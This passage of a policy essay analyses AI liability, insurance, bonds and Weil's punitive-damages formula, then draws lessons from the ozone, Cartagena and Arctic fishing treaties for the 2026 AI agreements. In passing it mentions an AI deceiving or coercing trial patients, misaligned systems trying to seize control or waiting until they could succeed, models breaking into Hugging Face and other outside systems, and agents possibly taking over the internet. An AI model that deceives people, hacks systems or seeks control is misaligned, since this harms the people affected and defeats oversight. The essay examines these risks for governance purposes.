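| Insurance from a company that puts the risk at 6% | 30 | 30 |
| Bond of 500, held for one year | 25 | 120 |

An optimistic developer expects to pay as little as its own risk estimate implies only under strict liability. Insurance costs the developer 30 for cover it thinks is worth 5, so the dispute over risk becomes a dispute over which insurer is right. Insurance also encourages care only if the insurer can see what the developer does and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't do this, a bond may work better because the developer's own money remains at stake.

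Bonds have worked for smaller hazards. The economist Judson Boomhower found that when Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds or buy similar cover, about 5% of them left the market immediately. Most of those that left were small, and they were more likely to have poor environmental records. Pollution outcomes improved sharply afterwards.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. Lawyers call a company in this position *judgment-proof*. If the developer in the example had assets of only 50, the optimist would expect full liability to cost 0.5 instead of 5. The developer would also gain nothing from a safeguard that cut the loss from 500 to 100, because either loss would bankrupt it. A developer's willingness to accept unlimited liability is therefore weak evidence that it believes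 its product is safe.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes insurance premiums as a way to charge companies for expected losses in advance and spread the charge over time. The law has to require the insurance, because a company has no reason to insure against debts it would never pay. But insurers can also go bankrupt. Weil said in 2024 that policies tended to cover at most around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so such a policy would cover about 1,000 deaths.

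The richest developers could pay for more than that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to compensate for about 13,000 deaths at the same value per death, though it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing. A disaster that killed a million people would cause a $10 trillion loss, more than 75 times what Anthropic holds.

Under a proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), rival developers would jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, in proportion to their riskiness. A formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue would estimate each company's share. Sharing the liability would give every developer a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but a large, careful company could owe more than a small, reckless one.

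The nuclear industry offers another model. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes strict liability up to a limit, with compulsory insurance, for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Governments could cover losses above the limit and charge developers a fee based on the risk they pose. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) favours such a scheme but concedes that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, because no one would be left to claim compensation.

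### Charging for the larger disaster

Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier, from a developer whose system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. The victims would receive ordinary compensation plus *punitive damages*, a further sum that reflects the catastrophe the developer risked. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives each victim's share of these damages as

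*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, based on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. *C*ₚ is the victim's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm expected from the system. *E*ₚ measures how closely the victim's type of injury is linked to the uninsurable risk. *E*ₚ would be 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury also halved that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

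In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces people into taking a dangerous drug, and some become ill. The system also carried a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, at $10 million each, extinction would be an $80 quadrillion loss. One-millionth of that, $80 billion, is *N*. Suppose 200 patients each suffer $500,000 of harm, so *C*ₜ is $100 million. If all their injuries are equally informative about the larger risk, the developer pays each patient $400 million in punitive damages, or $80 billion in total.

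Weil suggests estimating *C*ₜ from the harm the system actually caused. This charges the developer for the full risk only if such a harm was nearly certain to happen. If the system had a 10% chance of causing it, the developer would expect to pay only $8 billion for a risk worth $80 billion. To charge the full amount, the court would have to award $800 billion, about six times what Anthropic has on hand. A one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction would require an award of at least $80 trillion. Courts could therefore use this method to charge in full only for very small risks, while pessimists worry about much larger ones.

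The two sides would also disagree about *N*. An expert who put the extinction risk at one in 10,000 would ask the jury for $8 trillion. Weil replies that a jury would consider the risk from one system that had already failed, which is a narrower question than the general dispute over AI. Weil also argues that jury errors would matter little if they were not systematically too high or too low. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a fixed formula under which damages rise with the number of warning signs. That would leave juries less discretion, but somebody would still have to choose the formula.

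American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the ordinary compensation would be constitutional. In the clinical trial, the ratio is 800 to 1. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness themselves. A state legislature could drop it, but the constitutional question about the ratio would remain.

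### Whether small harms reveal large risks

The proposal assumes that systems capable of a catastrophe will probably cause a lesser harm first. Weil expects some misaligned systems to have narrow goals or to try to seize control and fail. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models partly fits this description, since it had an identifiable victim and did limited damage. Much would still be left to argue about, because the break-in alone does not show how likely those models were to do something far worse.

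Other dangers may give no such warning. If an AI system waited to act until it could succeed, nobody would have an injury to sue over beforehand. If a terrorist got help from a model but failed to make the weapon, there might be no injured person to bring a case, even if the attempt came close. Weil accepts that some types of catastrophe may have no near misses and would need other policies.

Developers might also learn to prevent only the small harms. A company could train its system to recruit patients honestly without making it less likely to deceive people when more was at stake. The formula partly guards against this, because the company would still owe punitive damages based on *N* if any related injury occurred. But if the company eliminated every injury that could lead to a lawsuit, it would owe nothing. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges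 the problem and wants the formula to put heavy weight on the link between the small harm and the large risk, but this would reward the right precautions only while some injuries could still lead to lawsuits.

### Insurers retreat from AI

Insurers have so far shown little interest in the role Weil gives them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes insurers preparing to exclude AI risks. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to give insurers evidence for pricing those risks, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Developers' own policies appear small. According to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, people familiar with OpenAI's cover for emerging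 AI risks put it at up to $300 million, and another person said it was much lower.

Anthropic warns in its October 2026 IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers' *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that the company's insurance had already been too small to cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

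Insurers can retreat in this way without sharing the pessimists' estimates. EconoFact attributes their caution to a lack of reliable data and a fear of extremely high costs. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon is especially concerned about a single mistake causing many losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing 100. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay 1,000 and will very rarely pay more than 2,000. If the companies all use the same model and would all fail together, it still expects to pay 1,000, but it needs 100,000 in reserve. The premium then has to cover the cost of holding that reserve as well as the losses the insurer expects.

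Governments could help by sharing the largest losses or collecting better data on incidents. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for public policies to build an AI insurance market, but mainly to speed up adoption. Subsidising premiums for that purpose would weaken the incentive they are supposed to give developers to be careful.

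### Bills to expand or limit liability

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. The National Law Review lists defective design, failure to warn and strict liability among the possible claims. Opponents argued, for example in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), that the bill would hold back American AI and the economy. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in June, does not list the bill among enacted laws.

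Illinois bill SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). In return, they would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The bill defines critical harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers could still be liable for smaller harms. The bill would therefore limit liability for the largest disasters, whereas Weil would charge developers most for the risk of causing them.

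OpenAI supported the bill, saying the approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass.

### Why an optimist may refuse a cheap promise

A developer may resist liability even if it privately believes its product is low-risk, because courts can make mistakes. Suppose it puts the risk of causing a loss of 500 at 1%. If courts never made mistakes, its expected cost would be 5. If it also saw a 5% chance that a jury would wrongly blame it for a loss of that size, its expected cost would rise by 25, to 30. It might reasonably fear such a verdict if a criminal had misused its model, or if several companies had contributed to the system that failed.

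Lawsuits are expensive even for a company that wins, and they can expose internal documents. Investors may also prefer a certain loss to a small chance of ruin with the same average cost. A developer facing full liability might lose business to rivals in countries with more lenient courts. Because users keep many of the benefits of AI while the developer pays for the harm, full liability could discourage the developer from offering a product that does more good than harm.

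Changes to the design could address some of these objections. A cap on liability would limit the danger of ruin, although a cap low enough to reassure investors would leave the largest disasters uncovered. A specialised court might make fewer mistakes. If a developer still refused after such changes, its claim to be an optimist would be less convincing.

### Liability in addition to regulation

In November 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should be responsible when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that obeying AI laws should not shield them from lawsuits. He called for regulation "in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with it.

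This form of liability is more modest than Weil's because it depends on fault. It needs a standard of reasonable care, which regulation could help provide. A developer that broke a safety rule would then be easier to sue, but following the rule would not prove that the developer had been careful enough.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) puts liability first because it gives developers, who know more about their systems than regulators do, a reason to use that knowledge. But he accepts additional rules if they leave victims free to sue. He has also suggested that a regulator could set the amount of insurance a model needs, based on the worst harm it could do, and allow its release only if an insurer would provide that coverage. This would make the insurance requirement an if-then obligation triggered by capability.

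### When no court can compel a state to pay

A state gives up very little by promising to pay other states for harm if it can refuse to pay later. A 1972 convention makes a state strictly liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. The Soviet Union paid other countries no compensation for the much larger damage from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident.

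States could instead promise to make their own companies pay for harm they cause. Treaties on nuclear accidents already require operators to carry insurance and specify which country's courts will hear claims from foreign victims. A similar AI treaty would let a pessimistic state's citizens recover money from an optimistic state's developers without suing that state's government. The optimistic state could still protect a developer by changing the law or ignoring a judgment, and would be most tempted to do so if it considered the developer vital to national security.

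A bond held in a neutral country would remove the need to collect from an unwilling state, but the parties would still have to settle its size and find someone to decide whether the state had forfeited it. A bond of $100 billion would cover only 1% of the harm from a disaster that killed a million people, and at 4% interest it would cost the state $4 billion a year. An optimistic government would see that as a large, certain expense for a very unlikely event, and might ask the pessimist to pay the interest.

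## Agreements concluded while the threat was disputed

Governments that disagree about a danger have signed treaties on it, though they seldom post bonds or accept liability for it. The ozone treaties of the 1980s began with research and moved on to modest cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms lets each importing country judge the risk for itself. A 2018 agreement closed the central Arctic Ocean to commercial fishing before any had begun there. Each treaty had advantages that an AI agreement may lack, such as low costs or a small number of parties.

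### Ozone: research first, then cuts

In Vienna in March 1985, governments could not agree on limits for CFCs, which many scientists suspected of thinning the ozone layer. The United States, Canada and several Nordic countries proposed a ban on most CFC spray cans, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed a measure it had already adopted. The United States had banned most of these sprays in 1978, and European producers had so much spare capacity that a cap would have let their output keep growing.

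The Vienna Convention included neither proposal. Its parties promised "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, but only within their means, and accepted no limit on any chemical. An annex lists CFCs among the substances "thought to have the potential" to alter the ozone layer, alongside carbon dioxide and methane. A sceptical government could sign without conceding that CFCs did any harm. The more concrete duties concerned research and data exchange. A separate resolution called for talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target date.

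In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. Expert reviews would begin in 1990 and take place at least every four years, so a sceptic could expect two before the deepest cut.

The parties could cancel that cut only by a two-thirds vote of countries that also accounted for two-thirds of the parties' consumption. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep the cut in place, so the default favoured the pessimists. Deeper cuts also required a two-thirds vote, but only from countries with at least half of consumption. Once adopted, they bound every party, including those that had voted against them, without a new round of ratification.

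The first ozone review led the parties to tighten their restraints, whereas the earlier reviews of the whaling and waste-dumping moratoria had left those in place. In 1990 the parties to the ozone agreement decided to end CFC use by 2000, and two years later rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had ten extra years and help from the Multilateral Fund. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the agreement.

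The cuts were also cheap. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A sceptic who saw only a 1% chance of these benefits would still have valued them at about $36 billion. The agency estimated that cutting without a treaty would bring benefits of $1,363 billion. It was justifying its own rules and counted benefits far into the future, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the true benefits were one-sixtieth of that estimate. The United States was therefore like the parties in the earlier example that put the risk at 20% and gain by acting whatever the other side does.

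Few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply. American producers expected regulation at home, so they wanted their European rivals to face the same limits. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained freely available. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal meeting. The treaty also put pressure on countries that stayed out, because its parties had to stop importing CFCs from them.

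The gradual design helps to explain why sceptics could sign in 1987 and why later cuts took effect so quickly. The low cost of substitutes better explains why the parties kept voting for deeper cuts. If substitutes had proved expensive, the same reviews could have ended in a stalemate like the one over whaling. An AI agreement could copy the voting rules, but it would have trouble finding a market leader that, like DuPont, expects to sell more of something else once the limit takes effect.

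### Genetically modified organisms: each importer decides

By the late 1990s, farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina were growing genetically modified maize and soya on a large scale, and their governments considered the crops safe. Many European and developing countries were not convinced. Six exporting countries, known as the Miami Group, blocked a draft treaty in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. Negotiators adopted a revised version in Montreal eleven months later.

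Under the Cartagena Protocol, an exporter must notify the importing country before it first ships a living modified organism, such as a new seed, for release into the environment. The importer has 270 days to decide, and the exporter cannot treat silence as consent. The importer must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment, which it can make the exporter pay for, but it may refuse the organism even if the science is uncertain. If new evidence appears, the exporter can ask for another decision, and the importer must answer within 90 days with its reasons. The importer can therefore refuse a seed without proving that it is dangerous or getting the exporter to agree that it is.

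The exporters won a large exemption in return. The notification procedure does not cover crops shipped for food, animal feed or processing, which make up most of the trade. These shipments need only a statement that they "may contain" modified organisms. Governments promised to settle the details within two years of the protocol's entry into force in 2003, but took until 2006. They also disagreed about whether trade law could override the protocol, so the preamble states both that the protocol does not change the parties' rights under other treaties and that it is not subordinate to those treaties.

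That compromise soon came under strain. In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina brought a World Trade Organization case against Europe over its long delays in approving modified crops. The panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had delayed unduly and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. These rulings concerned what a country must show before refusing modified crops, and the panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. It also declined to apply the protocol, because the countries bringing the case had not ratified it.

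About 170 countries have joined, so the protocol's success cannot be explained by a small number of players. It owes more to how little exporters gave up, since their main trade stayed outside the strictest procedure. The United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia have never joined, so the protocol gives cautious importers a recognised procedure without binding most of the largest countries that consider the risk low. The European Union later used a similar method to settle its internal dispute. Since 2015 it has let member states ban the cultivation of approved modified crops, and more than half of them soon did.

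A government could treat foreign AI models in the same way and refuse to let its citizens use them. That might work for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but it would do little against a pathogen designed abroad or a system that escaped from a foreign data centre. In the running example, the pessimist values the constraint at 50. If only a tenth of the danger came from models used on its own territory, the right to exclude them would be worth at most 5. Letting each party act on its own estimate works best when each party also suffers the consequences of its own decision.

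### The central Arctic: a ban before the industry exists

Thick ice used to keep fishing fleets out of the central Arctic Ocean, but in the summer of 2012 about 40% of its international waters were free of ice. Nobody knew whether enough fish would move north to support a fishery, or how soon. The coastal states wanted to prevent unregulated fishing. Distant fishing powers such as China, Japan and South Korea did not want the high seas closed to them permanently, and some governments doubted that a binding agreement was needed while nobody fished there.

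Nine states and the European Union signed an agreement in Ilulissat, Greenland, in October 2018. They promised not to let their vessels fish commercially in an area of about 2.8 million square kilometres until there were rules for managing the stocks. They also agreed to run a joint research programme and to meet at least every two years to consider whether the evidence supported a fishery. The ban began in June 2021 for an initial term of 16 years, after which it continues in five-year extensions unless a party objects.

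During the first 16 years, the parties can open the area to fishing under the agreement only by consensus, so a single government that is pessimistic about the risk can keep it closed. When that term ends, the agreement lapses if any party objects to extending it. A government that thinks the ban is pointless therefore knows it can eventually get out, whereas Japan felt trapped in the whaling commission. The agreement also came into force only after all ten signatories had ratified it, so none had to refrain from fishing while another fished.

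The ban has held so far, but hardly anyone has had to give anything up for it. The preamble records the parties' belief that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable in the near future, and no company had boats or jobs there to protect. Suppose an optimist sees a 5% chance that fishing will become worth 10 during the first term. The optimist's expected loss from the ban is 0.5, which even a small benefit, such as a vote on future rules, would outweigh. The ban will be harder to maintain if the fish have arrived by 2037, when the first term ends.

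In the Bering Sea, states waited until the pollock stock had collapsed before concluding a treaty. Fleets from several countries had caught more than a million tonnes a year in the sea's international waters in the late 1980s. The 1994 treaty included a relaxation condition that allowed fishing to resume once the stock in the Aleutian Basin reached 1.67 million tonnes, but fishing has never resumed.

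The AI equivalent of the Arctic agreement would be a ban on a capability that no company yet earns money from. Full recursive self-improvement may still qualify, but partial automation of AI research does not, because developers already depend on it. A party that expects the capability to be harmless and lucrative would also resist a 16-year term more strongly than the fishing powers did.

### The AI agreements of 2026

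The American and Chinese governments made several public commitments about AI in the autumn of 2026, and Britain proposed another. The table lists the parts of these arrangements that could make a duty depend on evidence, lead the parties to revisit an unsettled question, or compensate someone for restraint.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Date for review | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None tied to danger; companies should fix problems that their checks find | None for the terms; start-up deadlines in December and January | None |
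| US–China dialogue | None | None for any duty; next exchange due in November 2026 | None |
| US–China incident channel | An "incident", which neither side has publicly defined | None | None |
| Statements after the Shenzhen talks | None | None | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed | None announced | None announced | None announced |

### The White House Accord

Six American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

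The signatories disagreed openly about the danger. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, while Jensen Huang, who signed for Nvidia, had dismissed fears of an AI doomsday. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The government was also divided, and its new AI task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*).

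Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should assess them, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the process. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

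Optimists and pessimists can both accept this, because none of the four layers depends on how dangerous AI is. The Accord resembles the part of an if-then obligation that applies before the trigger is met, but it lacks the part that applies afterward. No audit finding would oblige a company to delay a model, and a company can decide for itself whether it has fixed a problem.

The signatories left out much of Amodei's three-step plan. His first step was embedded evaluators, who would have access much like an employee's and would report incidents. Under the Accord, companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The Accord does not include his second step, common limits on the pace of progress within democratic countries.

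The signatories and the government have since described the Accord differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Their agreement resembles what Mongin called spurious unanimity, since a pessimist could sign in the hope of stricter rules later and an optimist in the hope that voluntary controls would make them unnecessary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the pact a stopgap and reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation.

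Safety advocates have criticized Trump's phrase "morally binding", saying it is not the same as enforceable. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) adds that draft state and federal rules already include internal controls and outside audits. A company that expected to meet such rules anyway gave up little by signing the agreement.

In December the companies accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31 each should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor. However, the commitments are voluntary and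 set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also sets its own standards, so two companies could pass their audits with very different levels of protection.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue of 2026 during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A few days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

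*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely and give the same purpose, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". However, the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and reported that both leaders had agreed to use that term, while the English version from China's State Council kept "AI". Because the texts call only for an exchange of views, they commit neither government to a risk estimate or to any restraint.

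The two governments also disagree about who should make rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry called for the United Nations to play the central role, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The two governments could agree to meet regularly without settling this disagreement, which a treaty with limits and inspectors would have forced them to settle.

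The incident channel comes closest to containing a trigger. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. Even that definition would leave each government to decide whether an embarrassing accident qualified.

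Earlier agreements show how states could fill the gap. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without a duty to use it. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The Cartagena Protocol requires a country to warn its neighbours when it knows of a release that may spread a modified organism across the border and do significant harm. Both duties are triggered by an event, so the parties do not have to agree beforehand on how likely it is. Without such a duty, a government can decline to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when he refused a call from the US defence secretary just after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon.

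Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without describing them, and that China, in its account of the talks, called for AI to remain under human control. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

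The phrase could cover an officer who studies each target for an hour or one who approves a hundred in a minute, so both governments can endorse it without changing what their forces do. A narrower promise had already appeared in the White House's account of the leaders' meeting in Lima in November 2024, which said both countries wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was probably easy to make, since neither country had announced a plan to hand that decision to AI.

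None of the published AI terms includes a payment. The September summit also produced trade deals, including better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Negotiators who discuss AI and tariffs in the same talks could one day exchange AI commitments for tariff concessions, but no public evidence shows that they did so in 2026.

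### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published by his office. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI. Burnham also warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

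There is no treaty text yet. The G20 normally works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI, so a compact that every member could sign may contain little more than the principle that humans should stay in control, which the United States and China already say they support. An agreement to disclose incidents looks more promising, because governments that disagree about the risk of extinction can still want to know when a model breaks into a hospital's computers.

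Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. By contrast, the United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before it proposed the same ban in Vienna. A country that has already accepted a rule can show others how burdensome it is, and Britain would begin its campaign without that evidence.

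### Whether silence made agreement possible

None of the AI texts that governments or companies have accepted so far addresses the disputed questions. The Accord sets no limit on the pace of development, although several signatories had argued about one in the preceding weeks. The American and Chinese announcements do not state how serious the danger is or who should set the rules. Huang and Amodei were unlikely to sign the same answer to those questions that autumn, as were Kratsios and China's foreign ministry, so the omission was probably necessary.

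Other conditions also favored agreement. Only six companies signed the Accord, and only two governments agreed to the channel. Neither arrangement placed a heavy burden on its parties. The companies also had a common interest in reassuring the public after their models had hacked outside systems in a series of incidents, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. The same advantages helped the ozone treaties, and they could explain these agreements even without a clause that bridged a difference in beliefs.

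Leaving a dispute out of the first text need not be a failure. The Vienna Convention did so too, but it gave its parties a duty to exchange data, a procedure for adopting protocols and a target date for the next one. The Accord provides for regular meetings and mentions possible legislation, and the US–China dialogue provides for another meeting. Neither sets a date by which the parties must try to agree on limits. The ozone negotiators took 30 months to get from their framework to their first cuts. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is even roughly right, AI negotiators who took 30 months would finish well after the danger had arrived.
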